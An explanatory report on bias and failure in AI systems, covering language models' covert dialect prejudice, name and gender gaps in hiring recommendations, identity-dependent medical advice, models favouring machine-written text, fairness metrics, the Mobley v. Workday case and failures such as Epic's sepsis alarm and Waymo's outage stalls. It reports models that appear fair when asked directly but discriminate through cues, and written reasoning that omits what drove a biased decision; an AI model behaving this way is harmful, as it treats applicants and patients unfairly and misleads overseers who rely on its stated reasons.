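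In an earlier simulation of drug crime, described by Ensign and colleagues, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied PredPol, a commercial program, to police records from Oakland, California, and compared its predictions with an estimate of where drug users lived. The program kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far from the estimated crime rate. PredPol used no information about residents' race, but if past patrols had concentrated on neighbourhoods where one ethnic group lived, this feedback loop would keep directing police at that group.

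Lending and hiring data have a similar gap. A bank sees whether the people it lent to repaid, but never learns whether those it refused would have.

### Dialect and direct questions

A language model learns from text that includes what people have written about each other, rather than from a column of past hiring decisions. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) examines how models judge speakers of African American English. The researchers showed models short texts in this dialect and in standard American English, then asked about the person who had written them, without mentioning race. In half of the experiment, the texts were pairs with the same meaning, such as "they be feelin too real" and "they feel too real".

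The twelve model versions, from GPT-2 to a 2023 version of GPT-4, associated African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the speakers of the dialect and 62.1% of the others. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for speakers of the dialect and 22.8% for the others. No court decides cases this way, so these figures show an association in the models but do not estimate harm in real trials.

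The same models could sound unprejudiced when asked directly about African Americans. The adjectives that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then associated most strongly with them were all positive, such as "brilliant", while those they associated with the dialect were all negative, such as "lazy". GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, gave more favourable direct answers than GPT-3, which had no such training, but its associations with the dialect were not significantly better.

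Hofmann and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Developers know about open racism, so they filter it out of the training text and reward answers that avoid it, but the usual feedback data contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of two dialects equally. A model trained to describe a group politely may therefore still discriminate when a cue such as dialect suggests that someone belongs to that group. The models they tested are old, and the results do not show how current models treat dialect.

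### Names on résumés

In a 2024 study that is now mainly of historical interest, Wilson and Caliskan matched résumés with job descriptions using embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can compare them. According to *BiasLab* (2026), the models favoured names associated with White people in 85% of cases and never favoured Black men's names over White men's.

Newer models mostly give a different result. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked fourteen chat models whether to invite applicants for a first telephone interview. They used about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and 24,024 pairs of applicants, identical except that one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of White Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, recommended inviting only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant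 in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White applicants.

None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White applicants. Nine favoured Black applicants by 0.4 to 3 points, and four had no clear gap. A test with men's and women's names gave a similar pattern. In the table, positive numbers mean the model favoured White or male applicants.

| Model | Race gap, in points | Gender gap, in points |
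|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Both gaps for GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, are indistinguishable from zero. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in later training first reversed the bias and then reduced it. This explanation fits the data, but they studied only one model from 2023 and did not test the effect of training.

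A small average gap can also hide decisions that depend on the name. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total, but most of these differences cancelled out, leaving an average gap of three points. An opposite error in someone else's case does not help an applicant rejected because of their name.

Bias can also depend on what a model is asked to produce, so a model could select more women for interview and still suggest paying them less. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in versions that differed only in cues to sex and ethnic group. Every model gave the male version a higher average estimate, by 1% to 2.8%. The cues included wording, with men described as "decisive" and women as "empathetic". When only the name, title and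 pronouns changed, the male version still got a higher estimate from three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but from only one of four acting as a senior expert.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed that changes to the prompt can bias a model's hiring recommendations. They included an instruction against discrimination in every prompt, and in a simple test the models were close to neutral. Then they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from public careers pages. With details from Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points. Asking the models to reason before deciding removed the gap, but the gap returned when they were also instructed to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

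When Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases praising diversity from Meta's description, gaps of similar size remained, which suggests that those phrases didn't cause them. Their experiments lacked detailed job descriptions, so they don't establish how large the gaps are in real hiring. But the results show that passing a simple test is weak evidence that a model will be fair when given a different prompt.

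Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex. They found no mention of either in the model's written reasoning, so reading it would not have revealed the bias. Keita and colleagues cite work by Bai and colleagues (2025) in which models that passed direct tests for stereotypes still showed them when comparing two candidates.

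### Why deleting the attribute does not help

An employer might try to prevent this by removing names, pronouns and any mention of race. Karvonen and Marks tested models on résumés without names, adding only membership of a college's alumni network. Some résumés listed Howard University or Morehouse College, which historically served Black students, and others listed Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured applicants linked to the historically Black colleges. An applicant's college also indicates other things, such as prestige, so the researchers looked for evidence that race was responsible.

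The researchers used separate example texts to compare the models' average internal activity for Black and White people, and for men and women. The difference between the averages gives a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to race or sex. While the model read a résumé, they shifted its activity along these directions to the midpoint between the groups. This usually reduced the gaps to under one percentage point. It also worked when colleges were the cue, even though the example texts did not use colleges that way.

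The edit slightly lowered the four open models' scores on a general knowledge test, by 0.1 to 3.7 points. It also requires access to a model's internal activity, which most customers of commercial models do not have.

Deleting words or editing a model's activity would not have fixed the hospital software, because it predicted spending on patients rather than how sick they were. Even a model given no data on race would give a low score to a sick patient on whom little money had been spent. Deleting race from the records also makes the disparity harder to find, since an auditor needs to know each patient's group.

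### Medical advice that changes with identity

In some settings a model needs personal information to give good advice. A patient's sex can affect a diagnosis, and homelessness can affect whether it is safe to send someone home. The advice is discriminatory if this information changes it more than is medically justified.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025), who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and collected about 1.7 million answers. Each case had 32 versions, which differed in the patient's stated identity or left it out. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as doctors considered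 appropriate. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as rich.

An unnecessary psychiatric assessment can be discriminatory, as can a missing scan. The researchers used doctors' judgement as the standard for deciding which differences were excessive, though doctors can share the same biases. The study did not follow patients. *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, from the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai, describes tests in hospitals as a next step.

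Bias varies by model and task, so a hospital cannot assume that one model's results apply to another. Among three Chinese models in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Qwen recommended transfers more often for uninsured patients and rated women as needing less pain medication, while Baichuan was more likely than the others to leave ethnic minorities out of teaching cases.

### Text written by other models

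Models also tend to prefer text written by models, so they can disadvantage people who write for themselves. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which item to recommend. They presented each pair in both orders because some models tend to choose whichever item comes first. Human assistants also chose between items, without knowing who had written each description. The table shows how often the models and the human assistants chose the item GPT-4 had described.

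| Item | Chosen by models | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

If GPT-4 simply wrote better, people should have preferred its text about as often as the models did, but for products they did not. The evidence is weaker for papers and films, since only 13 people took part in total, six for each kind of item. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

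Hiring models can also favour résumés they wrote themselves. In simulations in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, 2025), applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. The disadvantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. The paper's conference version reports that simple measures aimed at a model's ability to recognise its own writing cut the bias by more than half. People who write without AI are not a legally protected group, but Laurito and colleagues warn that applicants may in effect have to pay for a good model to be considered fairly.

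### People who review the recommendations

Employers often rely on human reviewers to catch a program's mistakes. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reviewers correct biased recommendations or follow them. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were qualified and had work histories of similar quality; two were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose that person. The analysis covered 528 people and 1,526 rounds.

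The AI was simulated, so the researchers could control its bias. The table gives the results for well-paid jobs. Its last column shows the estimated chance that a participant chose two White candidates and one non-White candidate rather than the reverse.

| Recommendations | Share favouring White candidates | Participants choosing mostly White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
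| Moderately favouring White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favouring other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| No White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants followed moderate bias almost exactly and resisted extreme bias only a little. Even among those who rated the recommendations as poor, the chance of choosing mostly White candidates fell by about 45 percentage points when the system recommended no White candidates. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

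This is strong evidence that human review doesn't reliably remove bias, but the experiment made it easy to follow the advice. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants could use the recommendation to break a tie without choosing a worse employee. Each participant also saw only a few rounds, too few to notice a pattern. The system never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would accept a plainly bad recommendation.

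Some participants took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before choosing candidates, and others took it afterwards. For well-paid jobs, those tested first chose Black and Hispanic candidates about 13% more often. The specific comparisons were not statistically significant, so the finding justifies further research but does not prove that the test reduces bias.

### Human decisions are biased too

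The best argument for automated recommendations is that people discriminate when they decide alone. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. A later experiment with about 83,000 applications to large US companies found a smaller gap, which Keita and colleagues report as 2.1 percentage points and Gao and colleagues as 1.6 after adjusting for employer and occupation. GPT-5.4-mini's gap of 0.14 points in the other direction compares well with these figures, although answering a fixed prompt is different from filling a job.

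Software is also easier to test and correct than people are. Gao and colleagues had each model judge 24,024 pairs of applicants under identical conditions, which no recruiter could do. Obermeyer and colleagues went on to develop a corrected algorithm that was both fairer and more accurate than the original. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) argues that hiring software in general can be fair without losing accuracy, though it compares scoring tools, not workplaces before and after adopting one.

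Better prediction does not guarantee a fairer result. Gao and colleagues cite research on credit in which machine learning predicted default more accurately but widened the differences between racial groups. A biased hiring program can also affect more people than a biased recruiter, because many employers may use it.

Whether a program reduces discrimination depends partly on how the people it advises would have chosen without it. Wilson and colleagues' participants treated the groups equally without recommendations, so a slightly biased program could only make their choices less fair. The same program might make decisions fairer at a company whose recruiters were more biased than the program. An employer can't tell whether the program would help without first measuring the bias in its own decisions.

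## How is discrimination by an AI system measured and proved?

Researchers, companies and courts measure discrimination in several ways, and the same decisions can pass one test and fail another. If the predicted outcome is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect system generally cannot pass all the tests. To win in court, the people suing must show not only a bad result on a test but also what caused it, and employers and software companies usually hold the evidence. Nearly four years into *Mobley v. Workday*, a closely watched American case about hiring software, the court has not decided whether the software discriminates.

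### Four measures and one set of applicants

Suppose a program recommends some applicants for interview, and the employer somehow knows which applicants would do the job well, including those it turned away.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 300 | 300 |
| Would do the job well | 150 | 90 |
| Recommended, and would do the job well | 105 | 63 |
| Recommended, but would not | 70 | 42 |

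The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the program recommends. It is 58% for group A (175 of 300) and 35% for group B (105 of 300). Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US federal guidelines since 1978, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. Group B's rate is 60% of group A's, so the program fails this test.

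A program has equal error rates if it makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both groups. This program fails to recommend 45 of the 150 good applicants in group A and 27 of the 90 in group B, so the false negative rate is 30% for both. But it recommends 70 of the 150 unsuitable applicants in group A, a false positive rate of 47%, and only 42 of the 210 in group B, a rate of 20%. An unsuitable applicant in group A is therefore more than twice as likely to get an interview as one in group B.

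Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of recommended applicants who would do the job well. It is 105 out of 175 for group A and 63 out of 105 for group B, or 60% in both groups. The program is fair by this measure because recommended applicants from either group are equally likely to do the job well.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a program that some US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. Among those with no new offence on record, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who reoffended, it had rated about 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants as low risk.

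Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the ratings were about equally predictive for both groups. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants reoffended.

These findings do not contradict each other. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained the conflict with an identity that holds for any system that sorts people into two categories:

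FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. The identity follows from counting. The system correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) of the group as high risk. For each person it flags correctly, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV others. Dividing the wrongly flagged share of the group by 1 − p, the share that does not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

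Suppose a system has a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in two groups, with base rates of 50% and 30%. The false positive rates must then be:

- 0.5/0.5 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.7, or about 47%
- 0.3/0.7 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.7, or 20%

These are the rates in the hiring example, which has the same base rates. A developer could instead give both groups the same error rates, 30% for false negatives and 20% for false positives. The PPV would then be about 78% in the first group and 60% in the second, so a positive label would be correct less often in the second group.

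In the COMPAS data, the recidivism rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants, so some imbalance in the error rates was unavoidable if the ratings were to be equally predictive for both groups. The conflict disappears if the groups have equal recidivism rates or the system never flags anyone wrongly. This mathematical relationship does not establish that the recorded rates are accurate. The records show arrests and charges, so if police watch one group more closely, part of the difference in recorded recidivism comes from policing.

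### Which measure should govern?

Northpointe argued that a rating should mean the same thing for everyone, since a judge who reads "high risk" has to decide what to do about it. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) defends a version of this view with a thought experiment. Each person holds a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and people are randomly assigned to two rooms. A program that predicts each toss from the label alone treats everybody alike, but its error rates will differ between the rooms if one happens to contain more heavily weighted coins. Hedden concludes that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves.

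This is a good argument against treating every gap in error rates as discrimination, but equal predictive value is too weak to be the only test. A lender could ignore applicants' own finances and score them by neighbourhood, and the scores could still be accurate on average for each racial group. Reliable borrowers in poor neighbourhoods would lose out because the lender chose not to use better information. The test also checks predictions only against the recorded outcome, so the hospital software that predicted costs could look accurate while passing over sick patients.

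ProPublica's emphasis on error rates focuses on the people the system misjudges. Someone who would not have reoffended has a reasonable complaint if their chance of being labelled high-risk depends on their race. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that error rates are more relevant to fairness because predictive value concerns what to believe about people, whereas fairness concerns how to treat them. However, equalising error rates often requires a different threshold for each group, so two people with the same score may get different decisions. Since 1991, US law has barred employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests based on race or sex.

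Selection rates are practical because an employer can calculate them without knowing how anyone would have performed. Employers almost never find out how good the people they rejected were, so they can't calculate a false negative rate. But selection rates ignore differences in qualifications. US employment law deals with this by treating a gap in selection rates as the start of a case, and the employer can still defend its practice, for example by showing that a test measures something the job requires.

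Chouldechova examines the consequences of failing each test, using a hypothetical system in which a risk score affects a defendant's sentence. That seems right, because the harm from a mistake varies so much between settings. False positives matter most when the label can put someone in prison, and false negatives matter most when it gives access to extra medical care. In hiring, the natural first step is to compare selection rates, and the next is to check whether the criteria behind any gap predict good work.

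### Three kinds of audit

In a paired audit, researchers submit applications that are identical except for one cue, usually a name. If the outcomes differ by too much to be chance, the cue must be the cause. The auditor needs no data on real applicants and can test an employer from outside or a model directly, as Gao and colleagues did. Detecting a small difference requires many applications. If an employer invites 12% of applicants with one kind of name and 10% with another, a simple comparison needs about 3,800 applications of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

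Paired audits can miss disparate impact. Suppose a program marks down anyone with a gap in their employment history. Two copies of a résumé that differ only in the name have the same gap and get the same score, so the audit finds nothing, even if the rule excludes many people who took time off for cancer treatment.

An analysis of real outcomes can detect that kind of effect, because it compares what happened to actual applicants in each group. It is less able to show what caused a difference, because the groups may differ in qualifications, or the recruiter may have made the decision rather than the program. Auditors can adjust for experience and education, but if past discrimination affected those, the adjustment hides part of its effect.

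Sample size also matters. If an employer selects five of ten applicants from one group and three of ten from another, the second group's rate is 60% of the first's, which fails the four-fifths rule. But picking eight of the 20 at random would produce a gap at least that large about 65% of the time. With 10,000 applicants in each group, rates of 50% and 45% would pass the rule, even though a gap that large would almost never arise by chance. Samples of people in combined categories, such as older Black women, are often too small to support a firm conclusion.

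Many employers also lack the data. They may never have asked applicants about their age, race or disabilities. Auditors can guess race from names and addresses, but wrong guesses make the measured gap unreliable, and few records would reveal a disability.

An auditor with access to the model can run thousands of controlled tests, check which information affects the score, and look for proxies in the training data. This can establish what the program does with an application, but a convincing case about harm usually also needs evidence of what the employer does with the score. The employer may reject everyone below a threshold, ignore the score, or do something in between.

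### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools, and that all of them rejected him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. His résumé lists his 1995 graduation from Morehouse College, which could indicate his age and race.

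The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024. Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024) explains that one applicant's experience was not enough to show a broad disparity. Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. If every application had the same independent chance, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would get no offer. With so many applicants, long runs of rejection will occur without any discrimination, which helps to explain why one applicant's experience was not enough.

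After Mobley amended his complaint, Workday again asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that anti-discrimination laws did not cover a software vendor. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had handed it part of their job of rejecting or advancing applicants. Judge Rita Lin had asked about a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screened out everyone from historically Black colleges. If only employers could be liable, and they did not know about the screening, apparently nobody would be liable for that intentional discrimination. She let the disparate impact claims proceed but dismissed the claims that Workday itself had intended to discriminate.

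Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, calls a motion to dismiss "a legal 'So what?'". The judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so denying the motion is not a finding of bias.

The plaintiffs' burden of proof is much heavier. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) lists three things that a plaintiff must show in a disparate impact case:

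1. a significant disparate impact on a protected group
2. the specific practice at issue
3. a causal link between the two

That order, of May 2025, only allowed the court to notify people aged 40 and over and let them join Mobley's age claim. The standard was again close to plausibility. One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with those in the job advertisement and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The court reasoned that whether the system disadvantages older applicants is a question common to the applicants, even if employers give its results different weight.

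Workday denies that its tools make hiring decisions. It told HR Dive that its customers keep full control and that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". Customer control bears on causation and could be a strong defence. Saying that the technology ignores protected traits is not an adequate answer to a disparate impact claim, because such a claim concerns the effects of rules that do not mention the protected group.

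Workday also says that it tests its products rigorously for bias, but the plaintiffs cannot see the results. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the test data, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* reports that she also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no right to demand it from them. Some employers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for that data. The judge did order Workday to produce records submitted to federal agencies about its own workforce, since it uses the same tools to hire.

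On 22 June 2026, Judge Lin ruled that claims under California's anti-discrimination law could proceed, including those of applicants who live outside the state. She held that the plaintiffs had alleged a sufficient connection to California by claiming that Workday designed and ran the tools from its headquarters there. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also kept a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through "proxy indicators", such as gaps in employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add it. This ruling, too, was about whether the allegations could go forward. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* reports that in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether federal age discrimination law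 allows applicants to bring disparate impact claims.

In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants claiming race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On 10 November, Workday opposed this and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people, and that two companies built the three disputed features, which each employer switches on and configures for itself. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages.

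If Workday describes the evidence correctly, the plaintiffs have a serious problem with the age claim, since they need a measured disparity and a cause. Workday's weaker argument is that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If older applicants did equally badly relative to younger ones at both groups of employers, that would be good evidence that the features were not the cause. But this comparison requires figures for younger applicants too, not just a list of the plaintiffs' rejections.

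The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Private lawsuits like this one now matter more because the federal government has withdrawn from this kind of enforcement. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces these laws, supported Mobley earlier in the case, but Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump ordered the agency in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact theory.

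### Laws that require employers to check

New York City tried to make the evidence public without a lawsuit. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the audits compare selection rates only by race and sex, so they would not detect discrimination by age or disability, two of the main issues in Mobley's case.

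Few employers have published audits of the AI they use in hiring. *Null Compliance* reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, although surveys suggest nearly all of them use AI in hiring.

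These counts do not show how many employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Jacob Metcalf, who worked on *Null Compliance*, said this gave them "almost unlimited discretion", according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). An employer with no published audit may be breaking the law, may have decided that it is exempt, or may not use such a tool. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided the tools because of the law.

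Nearly all the audits in *Null Compliance* reported ratios above 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. This is weak evidence that hiring tools are fair, because an employer with a bad result could avoid publishing it by dropping the tool or deciding that the law did not apply.

The city did little to check compliance. It had brought no enforcement actions by September 2024, according to Columbia News Service. The state comptroller, New York's official auditor, examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, whereas the city had found one. The city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI, which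 is when applicants most need someone else to check. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

Changes to Illinois's human rights law, in force since January 2026, require employers to give notice when they use AI and forbid them to use it in a discriminatory way (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

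Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, covering lending, housing, health care and other important decisions as well as employment. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and made the state's attorney general responsible for enforcing it. In August 2025, the legislature postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026 to allow time for revisions. What Colorado employers must do in late 2026 may therefore differ from the 2024 text.

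## Why does automation fail in conditions it was not tested for?

Any test of an AI system covers only the cases that someone put in it. A system can pass and later fail because conditions change, because the model learned a cue that merely accompanied the right answer, or because the test could not distinguish a robust model from a fragile one. The best-documented failures in unusual conditions involve Waymo's driverless cars. In several incidents, the car detected the unusual situation but followed a rule that was wrong for that situation. Waymo's cars are nevertheless involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

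### When the cases change

Distribution shift can cause harm even if the model is as good at its task as before. Suppose a screening program catches 80% of sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, 67% of its alarms are right. In a general practice where 2% have it, only 14% are right, and doctors who see that many false alarms may start to ignore the program's alarms.

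The inputs can also change, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. Their meaning can change too, and a word that was a sign of spam last year may be the name of a popular product this year.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that accompanied the right answer in training but has no lasting connection with it. Suppose a courier company wants a program that spots damaged parcels in photographs. Staff usually photograph damaged parcels on an inspection table with a red mat. In a test set of 500 damaged and 500 intact parcels, the mat appears under 490 of the damaged ones and 10 of the intact ones. A program that looks only for the mat gets 98% right, while one that looks for dents gets 90% of each kind right.

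The company chooses the first program and installs it above a conveyor belt, where there is no mat and 5% of parcels are damaged.

| Program looks for | Accuracy on the test | Accuracy on the belt | Damaged parcels caught on the belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red mat | 98% | 95% | 0% |
| Dents | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The mat program now passes every parcel, including the damaged ones. It is still right 95% of the time because 95% of parcels are intact, so its accuracy in use would not reveal the failure either. Testing the program on photographs set aside for that purpose did not reveal it, because they came from the same table as the rest.

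In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found signs of a real shortcut in a model trained on X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. The model's AUROC, on which random guessing scores 0.5, was 0.93 on new images from the same two systems but 0.82 on images from a third. A similar model could identify which hospital system an X-ray came from almost perfectly, and because the pneumonia rates were so different, the hospital system alone was a good predictor of pneumonia.

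### Models that tie on the test

If the mat and dent programs had both scored 95%, the company would have had no reason to prefer either. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Training is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the test but behave differently in use.

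Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. On ordinary photographs, each copy was right about 76% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points across copies. On heavily pixelated photographs, the standard deviation was about 2.4 points. Models that look for diabetic eye disease also scored about the same on the usual test, but their scores differed more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data.

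A developer who picks the model with the top score is therefore choosing partly at random. More data from the same source won't necessarily help, since the models already give similar results on it. A stress test separates them by using cases chosen to differ from the training data in a way that matters in use.

### A sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, whose software holds patient records for many US hospitals, sells a model that warns of sepsis. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model in its own documents. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63.

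Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays. At the alarm threshold the hospital used, the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%, although it raised an alarm in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly.

Differences in patients and in definitions of sepsis may explain part of the gap. A shortcut probably also contributed. One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. Such orders help predict sepsis in past records, but they are little use as a warning because the doctor already suspects an infection. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found that the model did roughly as well as guessing once they excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to act.

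The pandemic then changed the mix of patients in hospital. Michigan switched the alarm off in April 2020 after a surge of spurious alerts. Across 24 hospitals, the same research group found that the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Some of the rise may have been justified, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker.

STAT, a medical news outlet, reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model. The new version used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and relied less on antibiotic orders, and Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Local training accounts for differences between hospitals but not for changes at one hospital over time, so another pandemic could still make the model less accurate.

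### Traffic lights without power

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing, as Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can cross, a precaution from Waymo's early days that had worked in smaller outages. This time so many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

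A queue like this can grow fast. Suppose remote staff can answer 100 requests a minute and normally get 40. If a power cut raises the number to 130, the queue grows by 30 a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one takes six minutes to reach the front. Staffing for average demand doesn't prevent this, because the event that causes one car to request help also affects the others.

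Two other problems may have made the failure worse. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks also failed, though Waymo's account does not mention lost connections. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, suggests that clearing a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard when remote staff deal with each car separately.

Mission Local (2025) reported that Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. Waymo's fix was to give the cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce the load on remote staff, but it leaves more decisions to the cars.

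### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stay stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars began driving past such buses after slowing or stopping for them.

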